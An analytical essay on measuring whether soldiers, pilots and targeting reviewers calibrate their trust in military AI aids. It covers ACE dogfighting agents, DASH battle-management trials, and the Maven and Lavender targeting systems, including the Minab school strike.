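In a general profile of the Picatinny laboratory, Barth (2026) reported that soldiers had recently tried eight controllers for remotely driven ground vehicles, and that some preferred one type but performed better with another. Dominic Cheng, one of the researchers, concluded that "it's not sufficient to just give Soldiers surveys and ask what they like". Although liking a controller is different from trusting a weapon, surveys alone are not sufficient for assessing trust either. The laboratory now expects the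 Army's Robotics Requirements Division to use its trust data in discussions about future autonomy. Basing requirements on the questionnaire would be risky until the team fixes it.

Razin and Alexander point out in *Developing AI Trust* (2024) that surveys also cover only what people are consciously aware of. An operator can sincerely report being skeptical and still accept every label when busy.

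Defenders of surveys reply that observing people's behavior does not show what caused it. Porter and Fealing note that people may rely on a system because they are bored or because the task is too hard to do alone. They also argue that nobody can measure trust accurately without a validated questionnaire, which follows fairly directly from defining trust as a state of mind. But a test can measure behavior, such as whether a crew will fire on a friendly aircraft, without measuring trust.

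Surveys are more useful for deciding what to fix. If an operator follows the aid's wrong labels and gives it top marks, showing the operator where it fails might help. If the operator follows wrong labels despite giving the aid poor marks, a tester should look for another cause, such as too little time to check them.

Razin and Alexander recommend combining surveys with behavioral and physiological measures, and official US advice partly agrees. But the Fort Carson trial shows that both kinds of data together may not explain why soldiers respond as they do. Brewer and colleagues suggested that the soldiers' responses reflected technology that was new to them and early in its development. It is hard to tell from the trial whether distrust kept soldiers from using the technology or lack of use kept them from trusting it. To find out, researchers would have to change one thing at a time, such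 as how much practice crews get with the same equipment.

Questionnaires that ask about a particular task may narrow the gap between attitudes and behavior. In *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed*, Lee (2025) presented a new questionnaire that puts people in a specific situation, such as receiving a suspicious email apparently from the company's IT team. In a pilot, the added context made the answers easier to interpret, though some participants seemed to have copied and pasted theirs. The link between answers and behavior was still under study.

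The Army's drone trial could have measured both with a small change. Before each drop, a soldier would choose between aiming by hand and letting the drone aim. The researchers would vary the wind or jamming so that a well-trained operator could tell when to take over. If the drones lasted through ten drops per soldier, eighteen soldiers would make 180 choices, which the researchers could compare with the drone's performance and the soldiers' questionnaire answers.

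## Flight and command-post trials of machine-learned systems

The Army's drone trials relied mainly on questionnaires. Researchers in Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program to develop software that flies fighter jets in dogfights, also recorded where pilots looked and when they took over the controls. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran ACE. In a separate series of experiments called DASH, the Air Force gave AI planning tools to battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight.

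ACE researchers found promising ways to observe trust in flight, but their published work does not show whether pilots' trust in the software matched its reliability. The Air Force has published figures on how quickly plans were produced in DASH and how good they were, but not on how often battle managers caught bad plans.

### How an agent learns to dogfight

DARPA began with a simulated competition, the AlphaDogfight Trials, to reduce the risk of the later flights. It chose dogfighting because pilots must master basic maneuvers before moving on to harder missions, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), which describes one team's entry.

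That team trained its agent by reinforcement learning. At each time step t, the agent receives the state of the fight, sₜ, such as the position and speed of both aircraft. It takes an action, aₜ, and gets a reward, r(sₜ, aₜ). Training gradually changes the agent's policy to increase the total reward it can expect, which researchers usually write as:

E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. Engineers choose the rewards rather than writing the maneuvers. For example, they might reward an agent for getting behind its opponent and penalize it for hitting the ground.

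The team trained several policies for different parts of a fight, and the agent switched between them as the fight developed. The team also used curriculum learning, in which an agent starts with easier tasks. The competitors' agents practiced against other finalists, expert human pilots, and DARPA's own agents, one of which behaved like a cruise missile. Using specialized policies could help a pilot a little, because a cockpit display could show which policy was flying.

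*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) reports that the winner, an agent from Heron Systems, beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0 in a simulator. Five straight wins are compatible with a true win rate as low as 55% (at 95% confidence), and the agent faced only one pilot. The score also doesn't measure whether a pilot supervising the agent would know when to take over.

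### The X-62A and its safety pilots

In December 2022, ACE teams loaded their AI agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. The aircraft made several flights over several days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). One team, from an Air Force partnership with MIT, trained a new type of neural network for live flight within six months.

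By September 2023, the X-62A was flying against a human-piloted F-16. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the teams started with defensive maneuvers, moved on to offensive ones and finally flew the aircraft nose to nose. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in just over a second, so a safety pilot had to recognize a dangerous approach well before the jets were that close.

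A safety pilot always flies in the X-62A, ready to take control. FlightGlobal reports that the safety pilots never had to intervene in the ACE dogfights. When Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the jet in May 2024, neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

These flights are good evidence that the agents could fly a real jet safely within the planned tests, but much weaker evidence about trust calibration. A safety pilot's main job is to watch the agent, whereas an operational pilot would hand over the flying to do something else. If the agent never did anything dangerous, the flights also can't show how quickly anyone would notice if it did.

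The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over 21 test flights, according to the U.S. Air Force. An official in a related program told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the program's team could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours. The official credited this speed to the X-62A's safety trip system, which disconnects experimental software if the aircraft goes outside set limits.

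Quick updates help engineers but make the flight record harder to use as evidence. Even if all 21 flights had used identical software and none had needed an intervention, the true intervention rate could still have been as high as 13% per flight (at 95% confidence). Because the software kept changing, the flights provide even less evidence about the last version.

Engineers have since tested another way to protect the aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flights in September 2024 with software that adjusts pitch and roll commands to keep the X-62A within safety limits. The method, control barrier functions, uses a quantity h that is positive while the aircraft is inside a limit, such as its height above a minimum altitude. The software changes a command if it would break this rule:

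dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number that sets how fast the aircraft may approach the limit. The permitted rate of approach shrinks with h and reaches zero at the limit. A human pilot tried to break the limits, and the software passed all 14 test points.

Such limits make safety depend less on a pilot's vigilance, and engineers can check them more easily than a learned policy. But an agent can stay within every limit and still choose a losing maneuver. Pilots may also watch the agent less closely once they know about the limits, so researchers should test for this in a simulator before relying on both the limits and the pilot's vigilance.

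The agents on the X-62A also had an easier task than they would in combat. The aircraft did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In its follow-on program, AI Reinforcements, DARPA plans to study fights with several agents, incomplete information and changing conditions. A pilot who had learned to trust an agent on the X-62A would have little basis for judging it in those fights.

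### Eye tracking, workload and takeovers

SoarTech led the first phase of ACE's separate line of research on trust, with the University of Iowa among its partners. The team modeled pilots' trust from physiological data and from how they interacted with the system, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*.

The usual method was to give the pilot a second job. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), a briefing by the colonel who then led operational testing of the F-35, described a pilot doing a mission commander's task while software handled most of the dogfight. A helmet-mounted eye tracker recorded how the pilot divided their attention. A pilot who trusts the software should be able to concentrate on the second job, so frequent glances up would suggest distrust.

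Some of these flights used a two-seat L-29 jet trainer. *Automating Flight Control* reports that the AI produced commands and a safety pilot carried them out. This sensible precaution makes the results harder to interpret, because the test pilot may have felt safe because a person was holding the stick.

The clearest published experiment is by Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*. The Test Pilot School funded it and supplied the pilots. Nine pilots monitored an autonomous agent in nine live-flight dogfight scenarios while managing a mission. Highland and colleagues identified three possible signs of trust that they could measure in real time, but each has more than one explanation:

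| Signal | What it may show | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot disengages the agent | Distrust | The agent was about to do something dangerous |
| The pilot cross-checks the agent often | Distrust | The second task leaves plenty of spare time |
| Mental workload rises | Effort spent watching the agent | The second task has become harder |

Highland and colleagues checked the signals against conventional trust ratings. Agreement with ratings is useful, but Porter and Fealing's cartridge experiment suggested that ratings may not predict what people do.

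Highland and colleagues left for future work whether each pilot's trust was appropriate, too high or too low. Researchers would have to compare the pilot's behavior with what the agent could do at that moment, because looking away for the same length of time is a good use of time if the agent is reliable but overtrust if it is heading for the ground.

Testers also need to compare takeovers with the agent's mistakes. Javorsek proposed counting flight hours per disengagement, modeled on the miles per disengagement that developers of self-driving cars report. Suppose two pilots each supervise 100 six-minute dogfights, and the agent makes a dangerous mistake in ten of each pilot's fights. The first pilot takes over in nine of the dangerous fights and one safe one, and the second in one dangerous fight and nine safe ones. Both average one flight hour per disengagement, although the second pilot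 lets nine dangerous mistakes continue and the first only one.

There were also far too few flight hours for that kind of statistic. Javorsek cited an estimate that a self-driving car would have to be driven 275 million miles to show that it was at least as trustworthy as a human driver, while the Air Force had perhaps one or two suitable test aircraft. He wanted squadrons of crewed jets to collect thousands of hours, starting with features that assist the pilot. Many more ordinary pilots would then use the software, though the Air Force would still need to record whether they were justified each time they took over from it.

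Later research partly funded by ACE tried to improve how pilots divide their attention. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, recorded pilots' gaze, head position, workload and trust during live combat maneuvers. The pilots did other combat tasks with and without a system designed to calibrate their attention. Their performance and trust rose with the system, and their workload fell.

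The gain in performance matters more than the gain in trust, because more trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agents too little. The agents' control was only simulated, but this could help in testing whether trust is well calibrated. Researchers could stage mistakes by a simulated agent while a human pilot kept the aircraft safe, and measure how long the participant took to notice.

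The published ACE research examined more than whether pilots accepted the software, but it did not measure calibration. Even the program's anecdotes are hard to classify. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that a pilot in one DARPA test switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. Whether this was undertrust depends on whether the assistant was actually safe.

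An operational tester would also have little official guidance on such an agent, because the Pentagon's AI test manual does not cover reinforcement learning.

### How the DASH experiments worked

In each two-week round of the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), teams from several companies and one from the Air Force write software for part of a battle manager's job. Battle managers then try it in simulated combat at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. The Air Force has kept the companies anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how much of each tool is machine-learned.

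The first round, in April 2025, had the clearest published design. According to the Air Force's official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), battle managers first worked through a scenario with only their existing tools. They then faced similar scenarios with the new software, and assessors compared the results. Because the aided runs came second, practice could explain some of the improvement. Having half the crews start with the software would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

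| Round | What the software did | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Proposed actions against a target or other object | Teams with software decided seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions; software errors on par with human ones |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Matched weapons to targets | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Software errors on par with human ones |
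| DASH 3, September 2025 | Produced courses of action | Under 1 minute, against about 19 for people | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | Combined all three tasks | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one officer's account | No error rate |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommended actions and produced courses of action | No figure | No figure |

The speed figures for the second round are hard to reconcile. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the Air Force team behind the series, said the machines were 16 times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, told The War Zone that the software took about 8 seconds and the operators 16 minutes, which is 120 times faster. The two officers may have timed different parts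 of the process. For a crew in battle, the time that matters includes checking the plan as well as generating it.

The tools can also produce too many plans for a person to check. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Checking all of one company's solutions in that hour would allow less than 0.6 seconds for each. The tools ranked their recommendations, so battle managers could review just the first few. The tester therefore needs to know how often the top-ranked plans are valid, which can differ from the average for the whole list.

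### The 97% and 48% results

Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that, in the third round, 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those that people produced. Seven teams built tools for that round, so this compares the best of several tools with typical human performance.

Ohlund gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems involving several military services, about 20 pages of briefing documents and an hour of intense time pressure. The participants were mostly used to air operations and worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. The software had not been used on this material before either, but the company with the 97% tool had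 cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written briefings into a form the tool could use. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The result is still impressive, because the job requires absorbing a lot of unfamiliar data quickly. But it does not show that the software would beat experienced staff at problems they handle every week. A fairer test would give the human planners the cleaned-up data too.

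The published accounts do not explain how assessors decided that a plan was viable, or whether they knew which plans came from software. Two experienced officers could disagree about whether a risky plan was viable. A tester would want several judges to score the plans without knowing their source, and would report how often the judges agreed.

Ohlund also said that the organizers saw no hallucinations, though 3% of the best tool's plans were not viable.

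### Bad plans and the people checking them

As an example of a bad plan from the second round, Claude said the software could pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for clouds that would interfere with the sensor. He blamed the errors partly on the short development time and said a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

The cloud example would make a good test because the plan looks sensible until someone considers the weather. The third round did not test this weakness thoroughly because the simulation could not fully include weather. Staff instead introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

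Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager in the second round, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognize a message. But the published results do not show how many bad plans battle managers saw, approved or rejected, or how often they turned down good ones, so nobody can calculate how well they told good plans from bad ones.

There is reason to doubt that they would catch most errors. One participant in the second round said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' weapons and sensors, and a junior participant in the third had no experience with electronic warfare. The tools were especially useful for suggesting options outside the users' specialties, but the users were least able to check those options. Recognizing a flawed plan may be easier than writing a good one, but the 48% result gives little assurance that users would do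 so reliably.

The evidence on trust is mostly anecdotal. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen started the third round as a skeptic and came to trust the software more, although she described some of its outputs as "about 80% solutions". Her view sounds reasonable, since she treated the plans as starting points, but whether her trust was calibrated depends on whether she could spot what was wrong or missing in them.

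Better data may exist from the second round. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that researchers from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing recorded operators' performance, workload and teamwork. It says the findings confirmed that AI could speed up decisions while "keeping humans at the center", but gives no workload or trust scores.

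Testers would need to inject errors here too. If a crew reviewed one plan for each of 20 problems, a tool that was right 97% of the time would give the crew fewer than one bad plan on average.

### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026, the Air Force linked AI tools in chains of three in an experiment called MASH. The first tool proposed actions against a target, the second matched weapons to those actions, and the third built a full plan around the match. Different companies built the tools in each chain, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

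Chaining tools can compound errors. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time and their mistakes were independent, only about 73% of the final plans would be free of error. An operator who saw only the final plan might also miss a mistake the first tool made. Testers could insert an error at each stage to see which ones operators catch.

The Air Force asked the operators in MASH to act as "expert evaluators", looking for weaknesses in the software's logic and reporting them to developers seated behind them. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the volume and quality of plans increased markedly in the second week. One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and could now finish five or six. Part of that gain may again have come from practice.

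A developmental test that puts users and developers together is an excellent way to find faults early, but crews in service will not have a programmer on hand to explain an odd recommendation or fix it overnight. For an operational test, the Air Force would need to freeze the software, bring in newly trained crews, leave the developers out, and connect the tools to the networks and data that crews actually use.

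A Space Force officer led the crew in the next round, in July 2026. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that software measured the decision process in real time, with and without the companies' tools. This gave crews and developers immediate feedback, but the release contains no figures for speed, errors or trust. Officials said they had designed the framework to move successful tools onto classified networks.

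Ohlund wants future experiments to include ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. Such problems would be more realistic but harder to score, because a crew that rejects the software's plan may prefer another good one. Testers could still include plans with a definite flaw, such as one that relies on an infrared weapon to find its target through cloud.

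## AI targeting aids in war: Maven and Lavender

The US and Israeli militaries already use software to help choose real targets, whereas battle managers have so far used the DASH tools only in simulated combat. The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets to US forces. Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to a journalist said their military's Lavender software scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants.

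Some accuracy figures for both systems have become public, but none shows how many of the systems' mistakes the human reviewers caught.

### From sensor data to an approved target

A target-nomination aid proposes people, vehicles or buildings to attack. In images, a trained program marks objects it classifies as tanks, for example, and gives each a confidence score. If the aid uses phone data, a program can score people by how closely their contacts and movements resemble those of known militants. Someone sets a threshold, and a human reviews the candidates that score above it. A lower threshold produces more targets and usually a larger share of mistakes.

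Maven covers more of the targeting process than Lavender does. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that in Iran, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the friendly unit best placed to strike each target and proposed munitions and a direction of attack. According to Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, the software can even connect the sensor to the weapon once an operator approves a target. This is roughly level 5 on Sheridan's scale.

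Fixed sites usually go through a different process. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) describes how US Central Command keeps a list of "deliberate" targets, compiled over decades and open to scrutiny by military lawyers. Reviewers check each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can request a software comparison of old and new satellite images of the site. The label on such a target comes from a database, and an aid that reads the database will repeat any mistake in it.

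| Stage | Possible mistake | How a reviewer could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry | A building has changed use since an analyst labeled it | Check the date of the record against recent images and public sources |
| Detection or score | The program takes a truck for a missile launcher, or a relative for a militant | Look at the original image or messages |
| Ranking and weapon choice | A doubtful target ranks near the top | Ask what the ranking is based on and what is nearby |
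| Last review | Civilians have arrived since approval | Take a fresh look at the site |
| Assessment after the strike | The military counts a wrong target as a success | Have someone else establish who or what was hit |

At every stage, the reviewer needs evidence other than the aid's summary. A reviewer who sees only the label and the score is in much the same position as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

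### What the public knew about Maven before the war

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 with Google as a partner. According to Democracy Now!, Google left after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter, and Palantir took over.

Pentagon data published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, against 84% for human analysts, Air Force Times reports. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. At the overall rates, a soldier who accepted every identification would get about 60 of 100 objects right, 24 fewer than an analyst working alone. To match the analyst, the soldier would have to correct 24 of Maven's 40 mistakes without changing any correct identifications. The data did not show how accurate people were when using Maven. The software has probably improved since then, but that information is still missing.

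The clearest public evidence on how people used Maven is one soldier's description. Katrina Manson reported in Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) that an Army targeting specialist could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, up from 30 without it. He described the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept."

His estimate implies that the average time per target fell from two minutes to 45 seconds. This may be harmless, because Maven may have cut the time he spent gathering data rather than the time he spent judging it. To find out, testers would have had to mix known mistakes into his 80 targets and count how many he accepted. If the Army ran such a test, it has not published the result.

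### The school in Minab

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. After 38 days they had struck more than 13,000, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. About an hour after the bombing began, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead.

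The school building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to Just Security, it became physically separate from the base between 2013 and 2016, with a fence, bright paint and playgrounds, but the US Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled it a military target. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

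The Pentagon began an independent investigation of the strike in March and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings that month, but O'Connor reported on November 26 that the Pentagon had still not released them. The Pentagon has not said publicly what part, if any, Maven played.

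The press therefore knows about the investigation only from unnamed officials, whose emphasis has changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that it was probably an ordinary human mistake. Albergotti's sources also blamed people, for missing changes in satellite images and public information about the school.

By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review were also citing Maven as a factor in the strike. In *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, Torpey (2026) summarizes their account to Bloomberg, which described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and over-reliance on Maven. Some users had expected the system to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is not clear why. The site was entered into Maven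 with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) lists the same three failures.

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that there was no evidence the company's software was at fault, and that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies".

A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because it had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report.

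### Did reviewers rely too much on Maven?

The accounts from March and September conflict less than they seem to. People left a wrong label in the database, and Maven used it. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise attributes the strike to outdated data and the process around it, and says that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role. Palantir's claim that the software worked as designed is compatible with the investigators' claim that users expected it to do something it was not designed to do.

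To show that over-reliance contributed, investigators would need evidence that reviewers checked less because they had Maven. Stale labels can survive human review without any AI, and this one had already survived for about ten years. If the September account is accurate, users expected Maven to flag old records, which is fairly strong evidence because it gave them a reason not to look for those records themselves. In that case the reviewers made an error of omission.

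But reviewers may also have used too little automation. A software comparison of satellite images could have revealed the new walls and the separate entrance, and Albergotti reports that it is unclear whether anyone asked for one. A reviewer can trust one part of a system too much and fail to use another part that would expose the mistake.

Speed was the other common explanation. Torpey reports that the pace of the opening assault left less time for additional confirmations. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind a target. Short review time is a problem for mobile targets, which may drive away, but the Minab site had been on file for years, and the missiles hit it about an hour into a war that the United States had planned.

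Carefully reviewing the opening list would have been a large but feasible job. If each of 1,000 targets took half an hour, about 31 people could have done the 500 hours of work in two eight-hour days. Time was short partly because there were too few staff. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no member of the Pentagon's teams for this work reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

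A simple test before fielding could have exposed the users' mistaken expectation. The Pentagon's AI test manual already covers how well users can predict a system's actions. Testers could have shown users a ten-year-old record and asked whether Maven would warn them about it. If many had said yes, the Army could have corrected the training or Palantir could have added the warning. No published test appears to have included this question.

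An ordinary accuracy test would probably have missed the problem. Testers who used the targeting database as their answer key would have marked Maven's recommendation of the Minab site as correct. They would have needed a separate answer key, such as recent images examined by someone who had not seen the database's label.

### Lavender's sample check and the 20-second reviews

Most public information about Lavender comes from *'Lavender'*, an investigation that the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers described the system to him. It learned the characteristics of known militants, then rated most of Gaza's population from 1 to 100. In the first weeks of the war, it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

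The officers said the army at first used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked. They found it was right about the person's links to Hamas in 90% of cases, and the army then approved its wide use.

Human reviews after that were very short. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. The main check was whether the target was a man, because the militants' armed wings had no women. This check would not catch the mistakes the officers described, such as marking a man who was related to a militant, worked for the police or civil defense, shared a militant's name, or used a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

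The Israeli military denied the account. In a statement that the Guardian published, it said it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. The statement said the military's directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own restrictions.

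The military and the officers disagree about what Lavender is and how the army used it. Both could be partly right about the reviews, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. Readers can't check the anonymous officers' figures, but a written directive is weak evidence of how long an analyst spends on a target. Logs of the reviews would settle much of this dispute, but the military has not released any.

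If the officers' account is right, the sample check did test the system's output. It estimated Lavender's precision, but not how many militants the system missed. The 90% estimate was also rough. If the sample contained 300 people, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 86% to 93%, so between roughly 2,600 and 5,200 of the 37,000 would have been wrongly marked. The estimate would also hold only for the threshold in use at the time. One officer said the number of people marked kept changing with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative.

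The bigger limitation is that the check didn't test the analysts who review targets. The staff who examined the sample were looking for mistakes and presumably had time to find them, so their result doesn't measure how many mistakes an analyst would notice in 20 seconds while working through dozens of targets. Israeli personnel were reluctant to take an algorithm's advice in experiments, but those experiments don't show how they would act under these conditions.

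### One accuracy figure, two review teams

Suppose an aid nominates 1,000 targets and 90% are valid, leaving 100 that are wrong. Ten of the wrong ones are women. Team A checks only whether each target is a man, so it catches those ten. Team B checks the original evidence and catches 80 of the 100 wrong nominations. Both teams also reject 2% of the valid nominations for other reasons.

| | Team A | Team B |
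|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in a sample check of the aid | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong nominations caught (of 100) | 10 | 80 |
| Right nominations rejected (of 900) | 18 | 18 |
| Nominations approved | 972 | 902 |
| Wrong targets among those approved | 90 (9.3%) | 20 (2.2%) |

The sample check gives the same result for both teams, but team A approves more than four times as many wrong targets. Across 37,000 nominations, the difference would be 3,330 wrong approvals against 740. (These are not estimates of how many people Israel wrongly attacked, since the catch rates are invented and an approved target may never be attacked.)

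An army could reduce wrong approvals by improving either the aid or the review. If reviewers still caught only 10% of mistakes, as team A did, cutting wrong approvals from 90 to 20 would require an aid that made only about 22 mistakes per 1,000 nominations, an accuracy of nearly 98%. Giving reviewers more time and better evidence might be cheaper, but a military can't compare the two options if it has measured only the aid.

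### Records of overrides and review times

A military that has already fielded an aid can still measure how well its reviewers use it. O'Connor quotes Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, who thinks the greatest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards." For each nomination, a useful log would record:

- the label and score the reviewer saw, the software version, and the date of each piece of intelligence behind them
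- which evidence the reviewer opened, and for how long
- the decision, and the reason for any override
- what an independent check later found about the target

The override rate alone can reveal a very weak review, provided the aid's error rate is known. Reviewers cannot catch more mistakes than they make overrides, so:

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

Team A overrode 28 of 1,000 nominations. With an error rate of 10%, or 100 mistakes, it could have caught at most 28% of them. A high override rate is harder to interpret. Team B overrode 98 nominations, which could mean it caught 98 mistakes, or rejected 98 valid targets and caught none.

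To tell these apart, a second group of analysts has to re-examine a random sample of approved and rejected nominations without knowing what the first reviewers decided. In a sample of 200 approvals, they could expect to find about 19 wrong targets from team A and 4 from team B. The rejections are needed because a military that studied only its strikes would not learn which valid targets its reviewers turned down.

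Review times help to explain the results but cannot replace them. A reviewer may need only 20 seconds to reject an obvious mistake, and can leave a file open for 10 minutes without reading it. How review time varies between cases matters more than the average. A reviewer who spends longer on old records and low scores is probably adjusting to the aid's weaknesses, while one who spends 20 seconds on everything probably isn't. Analysts could also check whether reviews get shorter when the number of targets surges.

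Injecting errors into live operations is dangerous because someone might act on a false target. Commanders could instead copy a day's target nominations into a separate training system, add some outdated records and wrong identifications, and have the same reviewers work through them at their normal pace. This would directly measure how often reviewers catch errors, although they may be more careful than usual if they know it is an exercise.

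The records should include near misses too. In a case Torpey describes, a chatbot gave a special operations analyst a false report that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, and American forces nearly boarded the ship. Nobody died, but a log of how far the false claim got, who finally doubted it and what evidence they had would show where the review worked and where it didn't.

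Maven's users now need this kind of monitoring for another reason. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that after the Minab strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. The features have reportedly caught some anomalies. But users who wrongly expected such warnings before will now have more reason to expect them, and may check old records even less. To see whether the features help overall, the Pentagon would have to count the stale records that the software fails to flag and how many of those reviewers still catch.

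## Why machine learning makes reliance harder to test

Engineers can often find the weak points of a hand-written rule by reading it, but with a learned model they mostly have to test cases. An image classifier can have hundreds of millions of parameters, according to the Department of Defense's AI guidebook, and few of them mean anything on their own.

Several obstacles to testing reliance are older than machine learning. Good earlier systems also made few errors, and test crews also had to use the equipment.

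### Failures inside the performance envelope

Testers can judge an operator's calibration only if they know what the aid can do. This is manageable for most physical equipment. For example, engineers can describe an aircraft's performance envelope as a range of altitudes, speeds and weather conditions. Performance mostly changes gradually within that range, and engineers know the main exceptions, such as the abrupt changes near the speed of sound.

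A learned model can fail at scattered points in its intended range, and the Department of Defense's guidebook warns that usually no theory predicts where. A very small change in an image can change the label the model gives it, so testers may be unable to reproduce a failure because they can't recreate the exact input.

*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) describes a Doppler radar, which detects targets by their motion and so finds fast vehicles easily. With slow vehicles, engineers must trade false alarms against missed targets, and the radar may be unable to tell a parked vehicle from its background. An instructor can therefore tell a crew which detections to doubt. Many autonomous systems, by contrast, have no comparable theory that separates easy cases from hard ones.

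Ten conditions with three settings each give 59,049 combinations, which is too many to test, so testers normally try a selection and estimate the rest. This works if performance changes smoothly between the tested points. With a learned model it often doesn't, and the estimates tend to make the model look more predictable than it is. Sparrow and colleagues point out that random sampling doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody knows how often each combination will occur in service.

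Suppose an aid labels 1,000 images of vehicles in haze and gets 950 right. Of its 50 mistakes, 40 come from the 60 images that combine haze with a low sun, so it is right on 33% of those and 99% of the others. Suppose also that an operator follows 95% of the aid's labels in both groups. Testers who looked only at the totals would conclude that the operator's reliance matched the aid's accuracy in haze, and would miss that the operator follows the aid as often on the low-sun images, where it is usually wrong.

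Testers who know what each vehicle really was can still count how many of the aid's wrong labels the operator followed in the test. Not knowing the range of conditions in which the aid works reliably mainly keeps them from predicting what the operator would do in untested conditions.

### Updates that move the errors

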